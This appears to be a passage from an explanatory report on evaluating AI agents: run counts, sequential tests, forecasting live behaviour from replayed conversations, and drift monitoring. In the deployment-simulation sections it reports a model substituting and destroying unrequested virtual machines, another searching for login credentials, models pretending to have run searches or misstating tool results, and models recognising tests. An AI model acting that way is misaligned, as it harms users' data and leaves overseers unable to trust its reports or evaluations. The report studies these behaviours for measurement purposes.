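Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances between runs of the same case. The remaining term, ω², measures how much the true difference between the versions changes from case to case. Adding runs per case shrinks only the σ terms, while adding cases shrinks all three terms.

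In Miller's example, 198 questions answered once each can detect a difference as small as 13.2 points. Answering each question ten times lowers this to 7.5 points, and no number of answers could lower it below 6.6. By the same formula, 1,980 different questions answered once each would detect a difference of 4.2 points with the same number of model calls. Adding new cases therefore helps more than repeating old ones, but new cases usually take work to create. For the publisher, a person has to write each one and agree on the right outcome, while another run takes only computing time.

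Repeated runs are more useful when the two versions are closely related, because then ω² is small. Wang compared two models trained from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified and found that the error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the error from single runs, so averaging 36 answers per task would reduce the total error to about a quarter. Most changes to a prompt or tool also produce closely related versions. A team that compares its agent with a competitor's should expect the two to fail on different cases, and so should spend more of its budget on new cases.

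The price of a run varies widely. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that the same job on one hosting service would cost $0.08 with one agent and $1.86 with another using the same model. At those prices, 113 runs would cost about $9 or $210. Running two versions nine times each on 500 coding tasks takes 9,000 attempts, which many teams could not afford for every change. They can run a small set of tasks on each change to catch large regressions and save the full comparison for releases.

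Rerunning only the failed cases saves runs but inflates the score. If an agent succeeds in 80% of runs on every case, and the team reruns each failed case once and counts a success as a pass, the expected score rises to 96% even though the agent is no better. Extra runs of failed cases can help the team find the cause, but the score should come only from runs the team planned in advance.

### When no failure has appeared

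For a forbidden action, such as cancelling another customer's subscription, the team hopes to see no failures at all. A clean result still leaves a limit on what it knows. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 independent runs without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, after n clean runs the upper limit is

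1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The publisher's 200 clean runs would put the upper limit on the rate of wrong cancellations at about 1.5%. To show that the agent wrongly cancels fewer than one subscription in 15,000, the level the publisher could accept, the team would need about 45,000 clean runs. The publisher receives that many requests in 90 days.

The runs also have to be independent and use requests similar to real ones. If the 300 runs are five repetitions of 60 cases, and each case either always fails or never does, the team has only 60 independent observations and a limit of about 5%. The limit is also little use against an attacker, who can choose the request most likely to cause a failure and keep trying.

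### Looking at results before the test ends

The calculations so far assume that the team fixes the number of cases in advance and checks the results once. In live use, people check the results every day, and each check adds to the risk of mistaking chance variation for a real difference. Suppose two versions are equally good, and the publisher checks after each of ten equal batches, stopping as soon as a standard test is significant at the 5% level. The chance of a false alarm is then about 19%, and it approaches 100% as the number of checks grows.

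One remedy is to decide in advance how many times to check the results and divide the 5% significance threshold among the checks, so that each of ten checks uses a threshold of 0.5%. This limits false alarms but makes real differences harder to detect. A sequential test lets the team check the results after every case. For agents that rewrite their own prompts, *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a sequential test that works like a series of bets.

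The test starts with a stake of 1, which stays the same whenever the two versions get the same result. The stake grows by half when only the new version succeeds and shrinks by half when only the old one does. The new version replaces the old one if the stake reaches 20. If the new version is no better, these bets are fair or unfavourable, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone looks. Eight wins in a row at the start are enough to reach 20. In the earlier example, 16 wins and 4 losses would bring the stake to 41.

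ZayxShawn tried the sequential test on Qwen models with up to 3 billion parameters, in runs where one helpful change was mixed with useless ones. The usual rule of keeping any change that raises the score accepted about three changes per run, of which 30–42% did not help. The sequential test accepted only the helpful change and needed about 18% fewer evaluations. When the helpful change was weaker, however, the sequential test gained 14 points, while the usual rule gained 18. Each experiment had only five repetitions, and none used live traffic.

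In a live trial each customer uses only one version, so there are no natural pairs. The publisher could create pairs by taking customers two at a time and randomly choosing which one gets the new version. To detect harm, the team would bet on the old version instead. It could also set a lower stake as the signal for rollback, since an unnecessary rollback usually does less harm than leaving a bad version in service.

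A sequential test controls the error for one candidate, not for a whole series. A team that tries 20 useless changes may still accept up to one of them on average. *evalci* therefore adjusts its results for the number of comparisons a team makes. Zeng and colleagues measured what happens without such protection. In repeated rounds of agent evolution on Terminal-Bench, the recorded scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When they retested the resulting agents, the real changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2 points. Here too, some candidates really were better, but a single run picked the better of two only about half the time.

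### When the same error keeps coming back

More runs give a more precise estimate of a success rate, but two agents with the same rate can serve customers very differently. Suppose two versions of the publisher's agent both succeed in 90% of conversations. The first fails at random, while the second fails only the 10% of customers who want to leave at a later date, and fails them every time. The second looks more reliable because its pass^2 is 90%, against 81% for the first. But if a failed request leaves the account unchanged, customers of the first version can ask again, and 99% will succeed within two attempts. With the second version, the same 10% will fail however many times they ask.

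NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, gives a real example of this difference. A group of models scored about 83% on average on two sets of reasoning questions, one about data in tables and the other about whether an argument is valid. Results varied more between questions in the table set, and more between runs of the same question in the argument set. Adding new questions would therefore be more informative for the table set, and repeating questions would be more informative for the argument set.

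Lowering the temperature can turn random errors into permanent ones. Miller describes a model that answers true-or-false questions with a single token. At temperature 0, the model always correctly answers a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always incorrectly answers one it used to get right 40% of the time. If its chances of answering each question correctly were originally spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the average score stays the same, but the variance between questions triples. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make a test less noisy, unless the system will also run at that temperature in production.

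One run is enough to find a permanent error if the golden set contains a case that triggers it. If no case does, repeating the existing cases will not reveal it. A sensible approach is to cover as many different situations as possible with one or two runs each, then repeat the cases that gave mixed results or where an error could do serious harm. The publisher's tests included no customers who wanted one more issue of a magazine, so running the tests more often would not have helped those customers.

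## Do results before release predict behaviour in service

The margin of error around a test score covers only the conditions of the test. Suppose the publisher's old agent fails on 3% of test cases and its new one on 2%, with enough runs to rule out chance. The team could draw three conclusions about live use: that the new agent will be better, that a particular failure (such as promising refunds customers aren't owed) will become rarer after the switch, or that about 2% of real requests will fail. One of these conclusions can be right while another is wrong. For example, if both agents fail twice as often on real requests as on test cases, their failure rates will be 6% and 4%. The new agent is still better, but its failure rate is twice the predicted 2%.

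### Early evidence from travel and medicine

The travel site Booking.com found little connection between gains before release and gains afterwards. In *150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez (2019) looked at 23 cases in which the company had tried to improve on a successful model, and compared each new model's gain on stored data with its gain on a business measure in a randomised live trial. The correlation between the two gains was −0.1 (90% confidence interval −0.45 to 0.27).

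This is partly because the offline and live scores measured different things. A model can get better at predicting clicks by recommending hotels almost identical to the one a customer is viewing, and the customer may then compare them all and book nothing. Each new model also had to improve on one that already provided some of the available benefit. With only 23 comparisons, a modest positive correlation remains possible.

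A hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed much worse in a new setting than its developer's figures suggested. The developer, Epic, which sells medical records software, had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the same model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the alert level the study examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all stays. Hospitals differ in their patients and in how they define and record sepsis, so a hospital that buys such a model needs to test it on its own records.

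### How Deployment Simulation works

Both examples suggest that tests should predict live behaviour better if they use real cases and the same measure as the live service. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation works this way. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with live traffic.

The method starts with a random sample of conversations between users and the current model. Software deletes everything after one of the user's messages in each conversation, and the new model writes the next reply. Automated graders check that reply for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, and the share of replies with each kind is the forecast for live use. A separate audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. After release, the same graders check a sample of the new model's live replies.

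The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. About 200,000 came from each of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from that of GPT-5.4. The sample excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, so the results apply to only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

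The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the live results, which protected the new forecasts from hindsight.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used Challenging Prompts, a set of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already used this set in its release decisions. The other method assumed that each behaviour would be as common as with the previous model.

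### Whether a failure becomes more or less common

Challenging Prompts covered nine kinds of forbidden content, such as hate and harassment. Over three changes of model, there were 27 predictions to make about whether a behaviour would become more or less common. In 13 of these cases, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 kinds of behaviour, the simulation was right for 84% of changes at least this large.

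The gap between 92% and 54% comes from five cases, three of which concern extremism. No model had failed any of the challenging prompts on that subject, so this method predicted no change and was counted as wrong each time. Extremist replies were also very rare in live use. A rate of 2 per 100,000 in a sample of 200,000 is about four replies, so chance could have affected these results.

The other two cases concern help with violent crimes. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures on the challenging prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the live rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. Results on requests chosen because they defeated earlier models may be a poor predictor of how a new model handles ordinary ones. Challenging Prompts was never right when the simulation was wrong. If the methods were equally good, a five-to-nil split in either direction would happen about 6% of the time.

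For changes smaller than 1.5-fold, neither method was much better than guessing. The simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9. The 92% figure applies only to changes that turned out to be large, and a team can't identify those before release.

### How often failures occur

Predicting the rate itself is harder. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, such a forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. Forecasts and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this is partly because the rates vary so widely. Some behaviours occur about once in 100,000 replies and others several hundred times, so even rough forecasts would produce a high correlation.

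The GPT-5.4 results that Williams and colleagues give for each behaviour include some very good forecasts and some very bad ones. Rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in service | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crimes | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
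| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts the model's own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast of how common this would be was too low by a factor of 21. It implied that the problem would almost disappear, but the problem became three times as common.

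For the last three behaviours in the table, the previous model's live rate predicted better than the simulation did. Over all 20 behaviours, the simulation was closer for 11 but no better on average (p = 0.66), so the researchers' main hypothesis failed. Compared with Challenging Prompts, the simulation was closer for 6 of 9 behaviours and better on average (p = 0.047). But the researchers had corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the live results, so they do not treat this as confirmation. With the original forecasts of 6 March, the only ones they made entirely before release, the simulation was closer for 7 of 9, but its average advantage could have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

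OpenAI puts more weight on behaviours whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was closer to the live rate than the previous rate was for 8 of these 11 behaviours, compared with 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a release decision, but dividing the results this way favours the simulation, because using the previous rate as the prediction assumes no change and is bound to do badly when the change is large.

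To find out what caused the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own live conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the requests were the same as in service, so most of the remaining difference had to come from how the simulation ran the model. This was the main source of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the cause was software that differed from the live service, and they have since changed it. When OpenAI repeated the check with GPT-5.5 for the GPT-5.6 system card (a safety document published with a model), the typical error was still a factor of 1.5.

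Errors of this kind matter less when predicting whether a rate will rise or fall, because they often affect the old and new models alike. The simulated harassment rate was about 37 per 100,000 replies for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the live rates were 56 and 63. The simulation underestimated both rates, but its prediction of little change was roughly correct.

The live rate also changes after release. For a typical behaviour, it varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next. OpenAI's updates to the instructions it gives its models may explain some of this variation. Even a perfect forecast for one fortnight could therefore be wrong for the next, and Williams and colleagues now think they should have replayed only the most recent conversations.

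### What replayed conversations leave out

Each replay ends after one new reply. As in shadow running, the user's next recorded message answers the old model, so nobody can tell how the user would have responded to the new one. If a customer asks the publisher to cancel a magazine and the new agent asks which issue should be the last, the record can't show whether the customer would answer, repeat the request or give up. Similarly, a replay of the GPT-4o update could have counted flattering replies, but not shown whether people would believe them or come back for more.

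A longer simulation would need invented user messages, and the results would depend on how realistic those messages were. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates of the model's misbehaviour. Users' reactions may still affect other outcomes, such as whether an agent completes a task that takes several messages.

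If a new model can do more or comes with a new tool, users will also try things that don't appear in the old conversations. The GPT-5 models were similar enough that this caused only moderate errors. The researchers warn against assuming that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it still recommends adversarial tests for rare, severe failures. At 500 requests a day, the publisher would need 400 days to collect 200,000 conversations, so it could measure only much more common behaviour.

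The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has only one reported success, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The audit would have found it before release if OpenAI had run it then. It was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period. A single, fairly common example isn't enough to estimate how often the audit would miss others.

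### Replacing live tools with simulated ones

To replay an agent's work, a team also needs simulated tool responses, so that the unreleased agent can't do real damage. Williams and colleagues had another language model write the responses. They gave it the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services.

They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. A judging model saw the real continuation of a session next to a simulated one and had to pick out the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no extra information and 49.5% when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With a newer model as judge, the error rate was 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra, so the simulations were still difficult to tell from real sessions,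 but no longer almost impossible.

A realistic session can still give an inaccurate forecast, and there is less evidence on forecasts for agents than for chat. The best evidence comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation indicated that this model would be more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI's employees began to use the model, OpenAI saw increases "of similar magnitude" in these actions. In one real session, the model could not find three virtual machines that a user wanted deleted, so it substituted three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on them.

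The simulation therefore predicted the direction of the change correctly, and apparently its size too. But some of the replayed sessions came from employees using a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not based only on the older model's traffic.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 seriously unwanted actions by Astra in a simulation of 54,218 replayed tasks, 53% fewer than the 73 by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra was flagged more often for searching for login credentials, an increase that the total does not show. The system card does not compare these figures with Astra's behaviour in live use.

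### Models that recognise a test

Some models recognise tests, and OpenAI reports that this has already affected the results of evaluations of whether models behave as intended. Replayed conversations should be harder to recognise because real users wrote the requests. To check this, Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests. Obvious clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

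The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated. These appeared in 0.018% of live conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. The rates were 26.8% and 1.2% in two groups of conventional tests for deception and cheating. A model can detect signs of a test without mentioning them, but both measures suggest that the simulated conversations resembled live ones.

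The evidence for simulated coding work is less reassuring. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The comparison with the original sessions is inexact because several models produced them. When OpenAI compared Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol only on tasks where neither showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it recognised the test, but it may have recognised some tests without showing this in its reasoning.

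### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to share their chats. The researchers replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer OpenAI models and compared the results with private live data.

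The public conversations gave a rough idea of live behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll report that estimates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were within a factor of about three of the live rate on average. Individual estimates could be much further off. Across all five models, 95% were within a factor of about 11, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could correspond to a live rate of about 1 to 110. For the same three models, Williams and colleagues found that estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations.

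WildChat was also somewhat useful for comparing models. Williams and colleagues' tests with it correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. The tests also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in live use, although people wrote the original messages before the behaviour existed.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for behaviours such as deception rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the error for replies that concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Predictions based on WildChat were worst for six behaviours involving agents and tools, with errors about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. About two thirds of the replayed conversations had at most two user messages, so they provide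 little basis for predicting how an agent will handle a long task.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat requests to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. But both rankings come from tests, and the researchers had no live data from the other companies. The agreement may mean only that both methods measure general quality. Outsiders can therefore make a forecast, but they can't check its accuracy without live data.

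### How far to trust each kind of prediction

The evidence is strongest that tests before release can predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common, provided that the test replays recent requests, the behaviour is fairly common and the change is large. This evidence comes only from one company's chat models over eight months and a less complete comparison for a coding agent. A team could reasonably delay a release if replayed conversations show a particular failure becoming twice as common, but a small predicted fall in failures does not prove that the new version is better.

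How well tests predict which version will be better overall depends on what "better" means in service. Booking.com's offline gains did not predict business gains, and Keeta's first retrained model scored better offline but did worse with customers. Replay has been better at comparing models when people judge live replies by the same standard as test replies. A team that wants to know which version customers will prefer still needs a live comparison. Tests can also miss a decline, as Anthropic's did in 2025 when users were already complaining about Claude.

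The evidence does not support using a test score to forecast the live failure rate. In the hate category, GPT-5.1 failed on 15.9% of the challenging prompts but in only 0.038% of live replies, a rate about 400 times lower. OpenAI says those tests are not meant to represent normal traffic. Replay comes much closer to the live rate, but its estimates are usually wrong by a factor of 1.5 and occasionally by a factor of 21, so it can't show that the publisher's agent will stay below one wrong cancellation in 15,000 requests.

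A team can check how accurate its forecasts are by writing them down before release and then measuring live behaviour in the same way. OpenAI has not always managed this. After forecasting GPT-5.5's behaviour, it changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the live results.

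## Can drift be detected before correct answers are known

A team needs to know which answers were right to measure live behaviour, but it often finds out late or never. A bank may count a borrower as in default after three missed payments in 12 months, so it can't fully check this year's predictions until next year. The publisher may never hear about some wrong cancellations. Naveed and colleagues explain that teams therefore use drift in the inputs and predictions as a stand-in for performance.

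### Comparing two windows

A drift monitor compares two sets of records. The reference window comes from a period when the system worked well, such as the month after release. The current window contains recent records, such as yesterday's. Software summarises the difference between the windows in one number, the statistic, and compares it with a threshold. If the statistic exceeds the threshold, someone takes an action agreed in advance, such as inspecting the data pipeline, checking a sample of answers by hand or returning to an earlier version.

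The choice of reference window determines which changes the monitor can detect. Suppose magazines' share of the publisher's cancellations rises by one percentage point a week, from 50% to 70% over 20 weeks. A monitor that compares each week with the previous one will detect almost no change. A fixed reference window would reveal the rise, but it might also cause an alarm every January, when people cancel gift subscriptions.

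For categories, a common statistic is the population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check credit models. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, define it as

PSI = sum over all categories of (P − q) × ln(P/q)

Here q is a category's share of the reference window, P is its share of the current window, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the split between magazines and newspapers moves from 50/50 to 70/30, the index is

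(0.7 − 0.5) × ln(0.7/0.5) + (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.067 + 0.102 = 0.17

By the usual rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and more than 0.25 means a substantial one. The index becomes infinite if a category appears in only one of the two windows, so software has to merge rare categories or add a small amount to each.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test suits measurements with a natural order, such as the length of a message. For each value x, it takes the share of records at or below x in each window, F_ref(x) and F_cur(x). The statistic is the largest gap between them:

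D = maximum over x of |F_ref(x) − F_cur(x)|

If 60% of messages used to have at most 200 characters and only 48% do now, D is at least 0.12. With n and m records in the two windows, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is approximately

1.36 × √[(n + m)/(n × m)]

With 500 records in each window, the threshold is 0.086, so a gap of 0.12 triggers an alarm. With a million records in each, the threshold falls to 0.0019, so even a gap of 0.002 triggers one.

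A large service would therefore receive alarms about changes that don't matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 bank customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. The KS test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a p-value of 0.15%, although few bankers would care about the difference.

The rule of thumb for PSI has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't account for the number of records. With ten categories, a very large reference window and 50 current records, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18. With 5,000 current records, it produces about 0.002. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe finding a suitable threshold by simulation. Software draws thousands of samples of the right size from the reference proportions, calculates the index for each, and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of the indexes exceed. For two equal categories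 and 500 current records, this threshold is about 0.008. An index of 0.17 is far above what chance would usually produce in that case, even though the change counts as small under the rule of thumb.

A simulated threshold still doesn't show whether a change is large enough to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest also calculating an effect size, which does not depend on the number of records. They treat a value above 0.1 as practically significant. The change from 50% to 50.5% has an effect size of 0.01, and the change from 50/50 to 70/30 has one of 0.4. A sensible monitor flags a change only if it is both larger than chance would explain and large enough to act on.

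### Measuring drift in text

Text has to be turned into numbers or categories before a monitor can compare it. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), the usual tools for monitoring language models apply the KS test to continuous measurements and PSI to categories. For the publisher's agent, the team could track:

| Measurement | Comparison | Possible problem | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|---|
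| Length of replies | KS test | The model has stopped explaining its answers | Customers are asking simpler questions |
| Share of refusals | Difference between two rates | The provider has changed the model's safety training | More people are making improper requests |
| Topic of requests | PSI | Customers want something the agent can't do | A seasonal offer has ended |
| Meaning of messages | Test on embeddings | A new kind of request has no test cases | Customers are using new words for old requests |

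An embedding is a list of numbers that a model calculates from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing embeddings can reveal a change that fits none of the team's topics. One test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), adds the average similarity between pairs of messages within the reference window to the same average for the current window. It then subtracts twice the average for pairs with one message from each window. If the windows have the same distribution, the result should be close to zero. To set the threshold for drift, software repeatedly shuffles the messages between the windows and recalculates the result.

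Another method is to train a classifier to predict which window a message came from, then test it on messages it has not seen. If nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time, and it would get at least 150 of 250 messages right only about once in 1,000 attempts. To help explain the alarm, the team can read the messages that the classifier most confidently assigned to the current window. They might all concern a puzzle app that the publisher launched last week.

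The measuring tools have to stay fixed. If the team changes its embedding model, every message gets a new list of numbers, and the team must recalculate the reference window. A language model that sorts requests into topics can drift too, and the monitor will then show a change in customers that did not happen.

### Fifty tests a day

A team that checks five measurements daily for each of ten publications runs 50 tests a day. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the team will get an average of 2.5 false alarms a day. Related measurements, such as the lengths of questions and replies, tend to cause false alarms on the same days, but the average stays at 2.5.

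The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level among the tests. Each of the 50 tests then uses a level of 0.1%, which raises the KS threshold from 0.086 to 0.123 when each window has 500 records. The team could instead keep the 5% level and act only if the same measurement crosses its threshold on two consecutive days. If the days are independent and the reference window is large, this produces about one false alarm every eight days, but it delays every response by a day.

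Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on US census records with 14 columns. Each day's records came from the same data as the reference, so every alarm was false. With 50 records a day, PSI caused an alarm on all 30 days. The average fell to 12.2 days with 150 records, 1.6 days with 200, and none with 300 or more. The KS test caused alarms on an average of at most 0.4 days at any number of records.

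Singh then made people gradually older in the simulated data. For the larger changes, the KS test detected the drift on up to 90% of days, while a classifier trained to distinguish new records from old ones detected it on at most 46%. MMD detected almost nothing with its default settings, so its low number of false alarms was no advantage. Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results list identical counts with and without it. The experiment does support setting a minimum number of records for PSI.

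### How many records a detector needs

In the influential paper *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared drift detectors on two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects such as cars and animals. They altered the test sets, for example by adding noise to some images, rotating some, or removing images of one class. They then gave each detector between 10 and 10,000 images and checked whether it detected the change at the 5% significance level.

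The best method used the output of the image classifier that the monitor was supposed to protect. For each image, the classifier gives a probability for every class. The researchers ran a KS test on each class's probabilities and applied the Bonferroni correction. Its detection rate depended heavily on the size of the change:

| Size of change | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
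| Small | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 82% | 96% | 100% |

Changes that affected only some of the images were also hard to detect. When 10% of images were affected, the method detected the change 25% of the time with 100 images and 66% of the time with 10,000. A new problem with an agent may likewise affect only a few of its customers, so days without an alarm are weak evidence that nothing has changed, especially for a small service.

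Rabanser and colleagues tested only images and left text to future work. They also gave each detector a single batch, whereas a live monitor has to check for drift again every day.

### Drift without harm and harm without drift

A drift alarm can be correct even when quality has not fallen. In another experiment, Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects, taken from angles in one half of a circle, then tested it on photographs from the other half. The drift tests correctly detected the difference, but the classifier was no less accurate on the new photographs.

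Drift can raise accuracy. Suppose the publisher's agent handles 98% of magazine requests and 90% of newspaper requests correctly. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 94%. When the mix moves to 70% magazines, the PSI rises to 0.17 and accuracy rises to 95.6%. A team that responded to the alarm by returning to an older version might make the service worse.

Accuracy can also fall while the inputs stay the same. Suppose the publisher extends its refund period from 14 to 30 days, but nobody updates the agent's instructions. Customers send the same kinds of messages as before, and the agent gives the same kinds of answers. If the new rule affects 10% of requests and the agent gets all of those wrong, its accuracy falls from 95% to 85.5%. No test of the messages or replies can detect this, because neither has changed.

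Checking a random sample by hand would detect it. An employee who knew the new rule would expect to find about 29 errors in 200 requests instead of 10. Even a few checked answers therefore provide information that no amount of unlabelled data can.

Rabanser and colleagues also propose a way to find out whether a detected change is harmful. A classifier picks out the new records that look least like the old ones, people label those, and the team measures the model's accuracy on them. In the experiments, this distinguished harmful changes from harmless ones. The method focuses labeling on the records most likely to explain the change, but it can be used only after a change has been detected, so it would not help with the refund rule.

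### Why accuracy cannot be calculated from unlabelled data

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, in general, no statistic computed from only the old labelled data and the new inputs can determine a model's accuracy on the new data. Accuracy can be determined only under assumptions that fix how the correct answers now depend on the inputs.

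An email filter shows why. Suppose half of all emails are spam, and links appear in 90% of the spam and 30% of the genuine emails. The filter marks every email with a link as spam and is right 80% of the time. Later, the share of emails with links rises from 60% to 80%. There are at least two possible explanations:

- **People are sending more links.** An email with a link is still spam 75% of the time, and one without a link is still genuine 87.5% of the time. The filter's accuracy is now 77.5%.
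- **There is more spam.** Spam and genuine emails contain links as often as before, but spam now makes up 83% of the total. The filter's accuracy is now 86.7%.

The unlabelled emails look identical in both cases, although accuracy has fallen in one and risen in the other. Statisticians call the first case covariate shift and the second label shift. If a team knows which applies, it can estimate the new accuracy by reweighting the old labelled emails. Garg and colleagues show that a method that is correct for one kind of shift will be wrong for the other.

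Many practical methods use the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. The simplest estimates accuracy as the average confidence on the new data. This assumes the model is still well calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. But models are often badly calibrated on unfamiliar data.

Garg and colleagues propose using a confidence threshold to estimate accuracy on unlabelled cases. If a model is right on 900 of 1,000 labelled cases, the team sets the threshold so that exactly 100 of those cases fall below it, say at 0.70. If 180 of the next 1,000 unlabelled cases fall below 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 82%. On a range of image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

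This method assumes that the share of cases below the threshold will keep matching the error rate. That is plausible when new inputs are blurred or unusual and the model becomes less confident about them. It fails for the publisher's refund rule, because the messages and the model's confidence are the same as before. The estimate would stay at 95% while the true accuracy was 85.5%. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like every such method, must fail for some kinds of change. A team can use these estimates to decide when to check answers by hand, but not to replace those checks.

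### The dispute over ChatGPT

When a provider changes a hosted model, its outputs can change even if customers' requests do not. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. They gave both versions of each model the same questions, covering mathematics, sensitive subjects, medical exams, programming and other tasks. They set the temperature to 0.1 to reduce random variation.

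In the best-known result, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The test had 1,000 questions, half about primes and half about composites. GPT-4's average answer also shrank from 638 characters to 4. The prompt told it to think step by step, but the June version usually gave only a yes or no. Monitoring answer length could have detected this change without a list of which numbers were prime.

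The first version of the study used only prime numbers and reported a far larger fall, from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. An essay published in response, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that people were mistaking changed behaviour for lost ability. The critics tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". On a test with only primes, this change in the model's usual guess looks like a large loss of mathematical ability.

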